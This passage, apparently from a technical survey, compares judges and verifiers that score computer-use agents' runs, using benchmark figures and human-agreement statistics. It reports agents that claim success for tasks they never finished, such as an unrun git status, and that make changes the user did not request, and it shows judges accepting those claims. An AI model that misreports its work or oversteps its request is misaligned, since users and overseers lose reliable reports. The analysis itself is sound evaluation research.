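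To detect a milestone, the method compares the text description of each action with the next milestone on the list. It converts both into vectors of numbers and counts a match if they are similar enough. The agent has to reach the milestones in order. In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone earn this extra reward. In a failed run, every step earns a share for overall progress:

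$$r_t = \frac{k}{K} + \zeta m_t$$

k is the number of milestones the run reached, and K is the number of milestones on the list. The term mₜ is the similarity score if step t reached a milestone and 0 otherwise, and ζ is a fixed weight. A failed taxi run that opened the claim and entered the amount would receive 0.5 at every step, plus a bonus at the two milestones. The ordinary outcome reward still applies, and the milestones count for less as training goes on.

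Zheng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and measured success on *AndroidWorld*:

| Reward | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Outcome only | 26.7% | 39.7% |
| Process reward | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| Outcome with milestones | 31.0% | 44.0% |

Adding milestones to the outcome reward raised success by about 4 points for both models. On the 21 hardest tasks, success rose from 3 tasks (14.3%) before training to 4 (19.0%) with milestones, and fell to 2 (9.5%) with the outcome reward alone. The two rewards therefore differ by only two tasks on this set.

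The method also needs a reliable way to recognise the first successful run, and *AndroidWorld*'s scripts provided that check. If a judge wrongly accepted a run that ended with a draft claim, the milestones would lead later runs to the same draft. Because the method matches descriptions of actions, a click described as "press Submit" could count even if the portal rejected the claim.

### Evidence that never reached the record

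A judge that reads every screenshot perfectly can still miss errors that never appear on screen, such as a wrong amount stored on the portal's server. An agent that tidies the Receipts folder with one terminal command may delete old receipts without any screenshot that lists them. A video with one frame per action also omits a warning that appears and disappears between two frames.

In other cases, the evidence was on the machine but the agent never displayed it, as when it stopped without opening taxi.pdf. A judge that requires proof will reject some correct runs, and one that relies on the file name will accept some runs where the file is blank. Changing the prompt or using a stronger model can trade one error for the other, but the judge still cannot see what is in the file.

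Wan and colleagues built a set of difficult runs for testing judges by looking for runs where their own system had little confidence in either success or failure. They describe these as runs whose outcome is not clear from the screenshots. Training could make such runs less common by rewarding agents for opening the saved PDF and reloading the claim before they stop, since the judge can't do either afterwards.

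## Human judgement, and how closely model judges match it

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with reference verdicts, which usually come from people who replay the same runs. People also write the judge's criteria and settle disagreements between two checkers. Human verdicts are the best available reference for tasks that no script can check, but they take a lot of time to produce and contain mistakes.

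### What human labels cost

For the benchmark of judges in *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), six graduate students in computer science first tried out the applications to learn what each could do. Three of them then labelled every run independently, after reading all its screenshots, actions and reasoning, and wrote down the grounds for each verdict. If the three disagreed, two senior reviewers discussed the run and either settled the verdict or discarded the run. The process reduced 1,128 runs to 1,019 and took about 800 hours, including a second review of the hardest cases.

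That is 47 minutes of work for each run in the finished benchmark, or at most 14 minutes each time one person reads a run. Training needs far more verdicts. Sun and colleagues give the example of a modest training run with 200 updates, each using 16 runs of each of 16 tasks, which requires 51,200 verdicts. At 14 minutes each, one person would need about six years of full-time work, and training would have to wait for the verdicts.

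This is probably why very little published work seems to use people's verdicts directly as the reward for a computer-use agent. Developers have people label a limited number of runs, then use those labels to build or test a judge that scores the rest. For example, ByteDance trained the judge for UI-TARS-2 partly on annotated data, and Wan and colleagues used about 20 human-labelled runs to tune the prompt that defines success for SeekJudge. Researchers have largely not tested whether an agent would learn better from human verdicts than from a good script or judge.

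Human judgement also enters through the judge's instructions. The Universal Verifier's prompts run to about 2,000 lines, which an expert revised over three weeks and 32 experiments. Rosset and colleagues then had a coding agent write the prompts from scratch, using the same design principles. The agent took 5% as long as the expert, and its prompts reached about 70% of the expert version's agreement with human labels. It mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual errors, while the expert derived general rules, such as separating minor complaints from critical failures. When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it improved them further, although some gains were no larger than the variation between repeated tests of the same prompts.

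### How far people agree

Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a set of labelled web runs by a small agent called Fara-7B. Their own experts labelled 140 of these runs, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106, with at least two people to a run. The table compares how often two people agreed in three of the labelling efforts.

| What people labelled | Agreement between two people |
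|---|---|
| Success of one agent's *WebArena* runs, in *AgentRewardBench* | 89.3% |
| Success of runs on four platforms, in *OSReward* | 83.3% |
| Success of web runs, in CUAVerifierBench | 79.6% |
| Quality of the process in the same web runs | 72.8% |

Percentages like these look better than they are, because two people who label at random also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

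$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the share of runs on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "success". A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The Browserbase annotators reached a κ of 0.57 on success and 0.45 on the quality of the process.

Agreement is lower still when researchers deliberately choose unclear runs. Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench, a set of 278 difficult runs, to test judges. About one in five of the runs that a human expert passed were failures according to the benchmark's final labels.

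Some disagreements arise because the request is open to interpretation. If a user asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference takes place, people may differ on whether an answer can leave out the secondary venue in Mexico City. They may also differ on whether an agent can book a table through OpenTable when the user mentioned Resy.

Benchmarks settle some of these questions by rule, but their rules differ. Suppose an agent files the taxi claim correctly but also signs the user up for a paid service. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CUARewardBench*, would label the run a failure because someone would have to undo the unwanted change. Rosset and colleagues would also label it a failure. Sun and colleagues would label it a success and give the side effect a separate low rating. A judge's verdict on this run could therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on another.

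People also overlook mistakes. The Browserbase annotators first labelled each run without seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning, then saw both and could revise their labels. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the filters correctly, so an annotator trusted the result and missed a cheaper car in the list on the screen. In another, the agent listed plausible services offered at a UPS location, but no screenshot showed them.

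Trained researchers can miss such details as well. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the annotators of *AgentRewardBench* had labelled as successes and considered 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot.

More careful reading would correct these errors. But people who see only the record of a run miss the same off-screen errors as the judge, such as a wrong amount stored on the portal's server. If both accept such a run, the benchmark counts the judge's verdict as correct. Agreement with human labels therefore measures how well a judge interprets the visible record, and can overstate how well it detects real failures.

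### Early results on web and desktop runs

When Lù and colleagues compared judges with the expert labels in *AgentRewardBench*, no judge had a precision above 70%. At least three in ten of the runs that each judge accepted had failed. Later judges do better, according to results that Wan and colleagues collected:

| Judge on *AgentRewardBench* | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% |
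| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 75.2% | 53.6% |
| World State Model | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| SeekJudge with an untrained small model | 46.3% | 90.1% |
| SeekJudge with its trained model | 74.2% | 79.2% |

WebJudge is right more often when it accepts a run, but it rejects more than half of the successful runs. SeekJudge produces a score, so its developers can also adjust this trade-off by changing the pass threshold.

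A model judge that does well on websites may do poorly on other computer tasks. The World State Model was trained as a judge on 860 runs of tasks in the Chrome browser. It recognised 72% of the successful web runs in *AgentRewardBench*, but only 20% of the successful runs in *CUARewardBench*, which cover ten categories of *OSWorld* tasks. The prompts may also have differed, but such a large drop suggests the training data was too narrow.

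Lin and colleagues had people label 272 desktop runs by seven agents, leaving out tasks that were too easy or that no agent had solved. The best judge they tested was GLM-4.5V, an open model, and its errors depended heavily on the prompt. When it was asked only whether the run succeeded, its precision was 77% and its recall was 93%. When it was also asked to identify redundant steps, the first mistake and a better action, precision rose to 83% and recall fell to 77%, while overall accuracy changed by only two points. Asking a judge to look for faults seems to make it stricter without making it much more accurate.

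The researchers also examined 53 of this judge's errors. In 19 cases it had the right evidence but reasoned badly, and in 16 it misread a screenshot, for example by missing that an agent had left the last few characters of a line without strikethrough. In 8 cases it lacked knowledge of the software. In one of them, the agent magnified the whole screen when the user wanted larger text, and the judge didn't account for Ubuntu having separate settings for the two.

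Only one of the judge's errors came from evidence missing from the screenshots. The task was to compress an image to under 600 kilobytes, and no screenshot showed the file size. This count probably understates the problem, because a failure that neither the judge nor the annotators could see would not be counted as an error.

To get more reliable verdicts, Lin and colleagues combined three judges, made from two models and two prompts, and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. Precision rose to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the runs they rejected had really failed. The published rates imply that the judges disagreed on about 94 of the 272 runs, so about a third received no verdict. A developer could leave those runs out of training, but they probably include the borderline attempts an agent could learn most from. The researchers did not test the method in training.

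### Twenty-seven judges under one procedure

*OSReward* is the broadest comparison so far. It covers 1,019 runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android by agents from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families, and some runs lasted 100 steps. People labelled 440 of the runs as successes and 579 as failures.

Sun and colleagues gave 27 models the same prompt, containing the user's instruction, the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning. Each model judged a run in a single call, without tools. The table shows five of the models. The results date from July 2026, so they do not include later models.

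| Judge | Accuracy | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected | Accuracy on hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% |

The hard subset has 284 runs, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed. It also contains more failures, with 198 failed runs and 86 successful ones. A program that always answers "fail" would therefore be right 69.7% of the time, the same as Claude Opus 4.8.

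*Balanced accuracy* shows the difference between the two. It is the average of the share of successful runs that a judge accepts and the share of failed runs that it rejects:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP + FN} + \frac{TN}{TN + FP}\right)$$

TN is the number of failed runs that the judge rejects. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 60 of the 86 successes (69.8%) and rejected 138 of the 198 failures (69.7%), so its balanced accuracy is about 69.7%. The program that always answers "fail" gets 0% on the successes and 100% on the failures, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. GPT-5.2 had 63% accuracy on the hard runs but only 54% balanced accuracy, because it rejected 60 of the 86 successful runs.

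The researchers chose these runs for their difficulty, so the score of 69.7% doesn't estimate how judges perform on ordinary runs. People found them difficult too. When three annotators split two to one, at most two can be right, so their average accuracy on such runs can't exceed 67%. On the disputed runs, the best judge may be about as accurate as a single annotator. The final labels are more accurate than either because senior reviewers spent extra time on them.

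### Why judges accept failed runs

Sun and colleagues report three false accepts for every false reject across the 27 judges, and about two for every one among the strongest judges. In two-thirds of all errors, a judge accepted a task that the agent had not finished. One agent had to run `git status` in a terminal. It never did, but it reported success, and several judges accepted its report. Another entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, although the formula returned zero and the source figures on the screen were nonzero.

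Judges commonly accept unfinished work more often than they reject finished work, but GPT-5.2 does the reverse. The paper's published rates imply that it wrongly rejected about 119 runs and wrongly accepted about 45, which contradicts the paper's claim that accepting unfinished work is every judge's most frequent error.

To find out what the verdicts depend on, the researchers varied the judge's input. Removing the text of the agent's actions and reasoning changed 22.7% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Removing only the reasoning changed 11.6% and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Changing which screenshots the judge received altered only 5 to 7% of the verdicts. This is no more than chance variation, since repeating the same judgement with some randomness in the model's output changed 6 to 9%.

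Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's account more than on the screen, and that a confident claim of success can therefore mislead them. This is plausible, but the text is also the only record of what happened before the last five screenshots, so even a judge that checked every claim against the screen would lose accuracy without it. A more direct test would change only the agent's final statement, for example from "The claim is submitted" to "I could not submit the claim".

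Variation of 6 to 9% in the verdicts hardly affects a benchmark score, because the changes largely cancel out. But in training, each verdict is the reward for one run. If only one run in a group of eight taxi runs succeeds, one changed verdict can remove the only positive example or add a false one.

Combining judges helps little. A majority vote of the three best was about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because strong judges tend to make mistakes on the same runs. For 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict, but nobody can tell in advance which one to trust. Letting judges reason for longer added 2.8 points for the weakest one tested and 0.4 for the strongest.

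Judges are also poor at noticing side effects. People rated the successful runs for actions outside the user's request, such as archiving an email and then restoring it. On this rating, the best judge had a balanced accuracy of 58.7%, compared with 50% for giving every run the top rating. So a judge that recognises a correct taxi claim may still miss other changes the agent made.

### OS-Shepherd, a cheaper judge

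The most accurate judges are expensive to use as a reward. At list prices, 51,200 verdicts would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 with GPT-5.5. Sun and colleagues therefore trained two open models as judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B. The smaller one would cost about $68 for the same number.

Labelling enough runs by hand to train these models would have cost too much. The researchers had several strong judges score each run and kept it only if they were nearly unanimous, which left about 85% of the runs. They then trained the models in two stages:

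1. The models learned to imitate the judges' reasoning and verdicts on about 97,000 examples from 70,000 runs.
2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO used about 3,100 further examples, mostly failed runs that the agent had reported as successes. The model earned 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for an answer in the wrong format.

The second stage used runs that the model misjudged in its normal setting but sometimes judged correctly on retries, so GRPO had both right and wrong verdicts to compare.

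| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Balanced accuracy, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model before training | 76.7% | 39.4% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 60.2% | 61.9% |
| Larger model before training | 82.2% | 51.1% | 60.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 62.7% | 64.3% |

Training raised the smaller model's accuracy on the hard runs by 21 points but its balanced accuracy by only 6. After training, it rejected 58% of the hard failures, up from 14%, but accepted only 66% of the hard successes, down from 98%. Since 70% of the hard runs are failures, being stricter raises accuracy even if the model is only slightly better at telling successes from failures. The improvement is more convincing on the full benchmark, where balanced accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.3%.

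OS-Shepherd may have learned, from its training labels, errors that the strong judges shared. On CUAStepBench, OS-Shepherd-9B had an F1 of 68.4%, compared with 74.2% for SeekJudge's trained model and 82.2% for the human expert. Sun and colleagues tested OS-Shepherd only as a judge and did not train an agent with it.

### Why the Universal Verifier looks so much better

Rosset and colleagues report that the Universal Verifier wrongly accepts only 1 to 8% of failed runs and agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This seems hard to reconcile with *OSReward*, where even the best judge accepted 11% of failed runs, and 30% of the hard ones. Much of the contrast disappears once false rejects are included:

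| Judge and runs | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, 140 in-house runs | 1% | 32% | 84% |
| Universal Verifier, 106 Browserbase runs | 8% | 31% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, *OSReward* | 8% | 27% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, *OSReward* | 11% | 9% | 90% |

The Universal Verifier also runs on GPT-5.2. With a single prompt and five screenshots, GPT-5.2 had almost the same error rates on Sun and colleagues' runs as the full verifier had on the Browserbase runs. Because the runs differ, the similar rates don't show that the two methods are equally good. But a judge can have a low rate of false accepts simply because it is strict, in which case it also rejects many successful runs.

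A false-accept rate of 8% can also mean that many passes are wrong. The published figures imply that only about 18 of the 106 Browserbase runs were successes. The verifier would have accepted about 12 of those and about 7 of the 88 failed runs, so more than a third of its passes would be wrong.

Comparisons on the same runs show that the verifier's design still matters. When Rosset and colleagues ran WebJudge with GPT-5.2, it accepted 26% of the failed Browserbase runs and rejected 29% of the successful ones. The Universal Verifier rejected about as many successes but accepted only 8% of the failures. Rosset and colleagues attribute this advantage to the design and not the model, but their own tests suggest that both contribute. With the rubrics held fixed, changing the scoring model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 lowered the false-accept rate on the in-house runs from 34% to zero.

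The labels probably favour the verifier too. Its developers refined it on the 140 in-house runs, so the 1% rate doesn't come from an independent test. The figures for the Browserbase runs use labels that annotators gave after reading the verifier's reasoning. Measured against their earlier labels, the verifier rejected 62% of the runs that those labels marked successful, and its κ with people was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two annotators. The claim of human-level agreement therefore depends on the later labels.

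Those later labels may well be more accurate, since the verifier pointed out real mistakes such as the cheaper Porsche. But a detailed argument for failure can also persuade someone to reject a run that was good enough. To separate the two effects, researchers could show annotators equally detailed arguments for the opposite verdict and count how often they change their minds.

The tasks also differ, which makes the comparison harder. All the runs in CUAVerifierBench are web runs by Fara-7B, which makes many mistakes that a judge can find. By the verifier's own count, Fara-7B made about 0.9 false or unsupported claims per run on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 0.4 for an agent built on GPT-5. Sun and colleagues included stronger agents and desktop software, and the Windows runs were the most difficult to judge of their hard runs. The verifier's false-accept rate could be higher on runs like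 theirs.

The WebVoyager judge shows that such results may not carry over to new runs. In its original test on 300 tasks, it reached a κ of 0.70 with human labels, as high as the agreement between people. On CUAVerifierBench, a version with a newer model reached only 0.31 on the in-house runs and 0.13 on the Browserbase runs, where it accepted 60% of the failures.

The fixed procedure in *OSReward* may in turn underestimate what the same models could do, because five screenshots are little evidence for a run of 100 steps. When Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with *OSWorld*'s scripts, agreement fell from 76% to 57% on runs longer than 16 steps, a drop they attribute to the missing screenshots. Some of the disagreements must be errors by the scripts, which often reject valid work. Giving the judges up to 16 screenshots in one call also did not consistently improve their results on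 the main benchmark. If more evidence helps, the judge probably has to select and examine it for each criterion, as the Universal Verifier does.

Sun and colleagues left specialised judges out of their comparison because these need their own input formats. Testing the Universal Verifier and a single-prompt GPT-5.2 on the same *OSReward* runs would show how much the verifier's longer procedure improves agreement with labels from people who had seen neither verdict.

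## Verifiers that inspect the machine after the run

Suppose the last screenshot of a taxi run shows the message "Saved" and a file called taxi.pdf in the Receipts folder. The file is blank because the agent printed the page before it had finished loading. A judge can't discover this from the record, but an interactive verifier can open the file before it gives a verdict. It can read files and settings that never appeared on screen, as a script can, but like a judge, it doesn't need anyone to write a program for each task.

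The verifier is itself a computer-use agent, so it can look in the wrong place, misread what it finds or click the wrong button. The main systems differ in how they decide what to look for and how much to inspect.

### ProRe: plan a probe, then compare claims

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides verification between two models. A general-purpose model, the reasoner, reads the user's instruction and writes a probing task, a short request for evidence that would show whether the instruction was carried out. A second model, the evaluator agent, specialises in operating phones and carries out the request on the device used by the agent being evaluated. For the task "Take one photo", the probing task was to find the most recent photo in the gallery.

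ProRe then reaches a verdict in four steps, shown here for the taxi claim:

1. The evaluator agent summarises the original run as a few claims, each with the steps that support it, such as "the agent saved the confirmation as taxi.pdf".
2. It summarises the probe in the same way: "taxi.pdf contains one empty page".
3. The reasoner discards any claim about something the evaluator agent did itself, such as saving the file by accident.
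4. The reasoner marks how the remaining claims relate (one may confirm, contradict or complete another, or have nothing to do with it) and decides whether the run succeeded.

On phone runs by three agents, ProRe agreed with the benchmark's scripts 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that read only the record. One of the agents succeeded in 7.9% of its runs, so a program that always answered "fail" would have been right 92.1% of the time. On that agent's runs, the judges agreed with the scripts at most 93.9% of the time and ProRe 96.5%. The F1 scores, which depend on recognising the rare successes, are further apart, at 25% or less for the judges and 66.7% for ProRe.

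Most of the benefit came from planning the probe well. Without probing, the system was 88.8% accurate. When it probed with a generic question about the task's key states, accuracy rose only to 89.5%. False accepts fell from 7.7% to 2.6% of all runs, but false rejects rose from 3.4% to 7.9%. Accuracy reached 91.4% when the reasoner planned the probing task, 93.1% when it also compared claims, and 94.8% when it could plan further probes after seeing the first result. On a benchmark the size of *AndroidWorld*, which has 116 tasks, the full six-point improvement is about seven runs.

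A badly worded probe can also omit part of the task. In one example, a user wanted to delete duplicate entries from an expense app but keep one copy of each, and the reasoner's probing task was to verify that the list contained no duplicates. An agent that deleted every expense would pass, because an empty list has no duplicates. The claims about the original run might still expose the mistake, but the probe has the same gap as a script whose author forgot a condition.

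The evaluator agent's skill matters too. When Dai and colleagues replaced it with a general four-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to 85.7%, lower than without probing. In their small desktop test of 100 *OSWorld* tasks, ProRe judged 92 runs correctly, and the best judges 88.

### VAGEN: read the record first

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, criticise ProRe for probing even when the record already contains the answer. Their verifier, VAGEN, is a single agent that starts with the cheapest evidence and stops as soon as it has enough:

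1. It reads the instruction, the last screenshot and a summary of what the agent did.
2. If these leave doubt, it opens earlier screenshots from the run.
3. If it still can't decide, it inspects the machine with shell commands, short Python programs or the mouse and keyboard.

The summary leaves out the agent's plans and intentions because a weak agent's reasoning contains many errors that could mislead the verifier. With the full reasoning included, VAGEN's accuracy on a weak agent's runs dropped from 85.0% to 82.8%.

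One run shows why the third stage is useful. A user wanted to switch on Do Not Disturb in Ubuntu. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed, and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success. The screenshots were inconclusive, so VAGEN inspected the live desktop and saw a notification still there. It opened the panel, found the switch off, and confirmed this with shell commands.

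Cui and colleagues argue that a task can be hard to do but easy to verify. Buying a book online takes a search, an order and a payment, whereas a verifier only has to open the order page. To test this, they used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, first to attempt the tasks and then to judge the attempts:

| Benchmark | Tasks completed | Correct verdicts | Steps to attempt | Steps to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
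| OSWorld-Verified | 55.9% | 83.1% | 28.5 | 17.4 |
| *AndroidWorld* | 62.1% | 93.1% | 23.6 | 16.5 |

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a verdict has only two possible answers. A verifier that accepted every run would be right in 55.9% and 62.1% of cases, the shares of tasks the model completed. VAGEN is much more accurate than that, so verification works, but the table doesn't measure how much easier verifying a task is than doing it.

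A comparison by Dai and colleagues avoids this problem, since an agent can't find a fact on a phone by choosing between two answers. Their evaluator agent completed 66.7% of probing tasks on AndroidWorld and 53.6% of tasks that required it to act. On AndroidLab, another phone benchmark, the figures were 65.9% and 27.5%. These results also support the claim that verifying is easier, although the advantage is much larger on AndroidLab.

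The 83.1% is VAGEN's agreement with *OSWorld*'s scripts. Two researchers reviewed the runs that the scripts had marked as failures and agreed that 34 of the 361 runs had succeeded. VAGEN's accuracy against the corrected labels was 92.9%. The published rates imply that VAGEN had already accepted nearly all of the runs whose labels changed, which is good evidence that it recognises valid solutions that the scripts did not allow for.

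Inspecting the machine accounts for a modest part of this accuracy. Removing all the inspection tools lowered VAGEN's agreement with the scripts from 83.1% to 78.5%. Removing only the mouse and keyboard lowered it to 79.4%, and removing only the shell and Python to 82.0%. An agent trained with VAGEN as the reward completed 34.3% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, compared with 30.5% for one trained with ProRe.

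### VeriCUA: learn what to check and when to stop

ProRe and VAGEN use prompts to tell a model how to verify. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026; not the CUA-Gym team) instead trained a model to verify. They argue that an instruction and some screenshots can suggest a plausible check but don't reveal whether it will find anything, so a model has to learn this by carrying out checks and finding out whether its verdicts were right.

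VeriCUA consists of a Judge, which the researchers train, and a Probe, a ready-made agent for operating software that they leave unchanged. The two work in a loop:

1. The Judge reads the instruction, the list of the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five criteria and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved.
2. If every criterion is satisfied, the verdict is success. If any is violated, the verdict is failure. In both cases the loop ends.
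3. Otherwise the Judge sends the unresolved criteria to the Probe, which inspects the machine for up to 15 steps and returns screenshots and an updated status for each criterion.
4. The Judge reconsiders. It can call the Probe twice at most.

For the taxi claim, the Judge might mark the date and amount as satisfied, because both are visible in a screenshot, and have the Probe check only whether taxi.pdf shows the confirmation.

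The wording of a criterion determines how much work the Probe has to do. One task was to disable the Presenter Console in a presentation program. The trained Judge's criterion said the setting was under Tools and then Options, and the Probe checked it in two steps. When the criterion left out the location, the Probe took nine steps and never found the setting. Another task required speaker notes on every slide. GPT-5.4, acting as the Judge, required a slide-by-slide comparison and reached no verdict, while the trained Judge had the Probe look for a single slide without notes, which is enough to prove failure.

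### One attempt per final state

GRPO compares attempts from the same starting state. This creates a problem for training the Judge that does not arise for the agent, because the Judge starts where one particular run ended. Repeating the agent's clicks may not reproduce that state, and two machines with identical screenshots may still differ in an unsaved edit or a hidden setting. An inspection can also change the state that the next one starts from.

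In principle, a snapshot of the virtual machine could preserve the final state for several attempts. Cui and colleagues considered this for VAGEN but found that saving and restoring so many snapshots would take too much time and storage. The limit of one attempt is therefore partly due to these demands on a virtual machine, but on a live website there may be no way to copy the state.

VeriCUA's training makes one attempt per final state and compares it with attempts on other runs in the same batch:

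$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}}$$

This is GRPO's formula with a small constant ε in the denominator and with the mean μ_B and variance σ_B² computed over the whole batch. The comparison is noisier than GRPO's because an attempt can earn an above-average reward just by starting from a run that was easy to judge.

It also can't show directly whether a probe was necessary, since nobody knows what the same Judge would have concluded without it. The researchers therefore built a preference into the reward:

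| Final verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A correct verdict is worth more if the Judge did not need the Probe, and a wrong one costs more if it did not use it. Suppose the Judge would be right with probability p if it stopped now, and with probability q after probing. Leaving unresolved verdicts aside, the expected rewards are:

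$$\text{stop: } p - 0.7(1-p) = 1.7p - 0.7 \qquad \text{probe: } 0.7q - 0.3(1-q) = q - 0.3$$

The Judge does better by probing only if q is greater than 1.7p − 0.4. Even if a probe were certain to reveal the truth (q = 1), the Judge should stop once it is more than about 82% sure. A Judge that is 85% sure about taxi.pdf should therefore accept the run without opening the file, and it will be wrong in about one such case in seven. The schedule also penalises false accepts and false rejects equally. A developer who worries more about blank PDFs than about the effort of opening them would have to choose different numbers.

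### What the trained Judge achieved

The researchers trained the Judge only on OSWorld and tested it on 414 OSWorld runs, 100 runs from the phone benchmark MobileWorld, and 100 from a hard subset of WebArena-Verified. The table shows how often each Judge agreed with the benchmarks' scripts. On each benchmark, all the Judges worked in the same loop with the same Probe.

| Judge | *OSWorld* | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
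|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.9% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

Prompted Judges ranging from four billion parameters to the size of GPT-5.4 averaged between 68 and 70%, and examples in the prompt barely helped. *VeriCUA* concludes that the strategy matters more than the size of the model, but the results on individual benchmarks support only the narrower conclusion that training can make a small model about as good as a much larger one on *OSWorld*. There, GPT-5.4 was eight points better than the small model when both were prompted, but practically equal to it after the small model was trained. The trained model also needed less than half as much work from the Probe as GPT-5.4 with examples. GPT-5.4's average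 is low because it did badly on phones. Size clearly mattered before training among even smaller models, since a prompted Judge with one billion parameters averaged only 50.5%. Training raised that to 71.6%.

On *OSWorld*, training the Judge to imitate about 1,270 verification records from Kimi-K2.6, selected because their verdicts were correct, raised its agreement from 73.7% to 79.4%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 82.0%, so more than two-thirds of the gain came from imitation.

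Access to the machine also raised the trained Judge's agreement on *OSWorld*, from 74.1% without the Probe to 82.0% with up to two rounds of probing. Some of this difference may arise because a Judge without the Probe has to leave difficult runs unresolved, and an unresolved verdict never matches a label.

The researchers then trained an agent with GRPO, using VeriCUA's verdicts as the reward. They measured the share of tasks the agent completed at least once in four attempts, on 206 single-application tasks used in training and 74 multi-application tasks held out of training.

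| Reward used in training | All 280 tasks | Multi-application tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original agent) | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| VeriCUA with a prompted Judge | 45.7% | 20.3% |
| VeriCUA with the trained Judge | 47.1% | 23.0% |

The 3.2-point gain from the trained Judge is nine more tasks, four of them multi-application tasks. Its advantage over the prompted Judge is only four tasks out of 280, so a second training run could easily change the difference. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained on the scripts' verdicts, so it's unclear how much more the agent would have improved without the Judge's errors.

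During this training, the trained Judge tried to use the Probe for only 4.3% of the runs, so evidence from the live machine can have changed at most about 4% of the rewards. The agent's improvement therefore mainly shows that the Judge can assess runs well from the record. The trained Judge wrongly rejected successful runs less often than the prompted Judge did, with a false-reject rate of 4.6% compared with 10.0%. Probing is probably rare partly because the reward schedule trains the Judge to stop when it is fairly confident. Many of a small agent's failures may also be obvious from the screenshots.

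### Why VAGEN scores 93% in one paper and 64% in another

The *VeriCUA* researchers also tested VAGEN and report an average agreement of 64.0%, far below the 92.9% that Cui and colleagues give. The two figures measure different things:

| Source | Model | Runs | Labels from | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld-Verified | scripts, corrected by people | 92.9% |
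| Cui and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld-Verified | scripts | 83.1% |
| *VeriCUA* | Qwen3-VL-4B | *OSWorld* | scripts | 65.3% |
| *VeriCUA* | Qwen3-VL-4B | average of three benchmarks | scripts | 64.0% |

About ten points of the gap come from the labels, and only one from averaging over three benchmarks. The remaining 18 points separate two tests on *OSWorld* tasks with scripted labels. The runs come from different agents, and *VeriCUA* kept only runs whose result was the same in six repetitions, but the model is probably the main reason for the difference. VAGEN uses one model to plan the checks, operate the machine and interpret the results, which is hard for a model with four billion parameters. The Judge in VeriCUA can leave operating the machine to a specialised Probe, so even its prompted version reached 73.7% with the same small model.

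Neither paper compares VAGEN using a strong model with the trained Judge on the same runs. For someone limited to a small model, VeriCUA's design looks better. With a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN may be just as accurate and needs no training.

Errors in the scripts also limit what any of these agreement figures can show. In VAGEN's test, a verifier that agreed with the corrected labels on every run would have agreed with the scripts on only 90.6% of runs. VeriCUA's Judge also learned from scripted labels, so training penalised it whenever it correctly accepted a run that a script had wrongly failed. It may therefore have learned to reject some valid solutions.

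### What inspection costs and what it can miss

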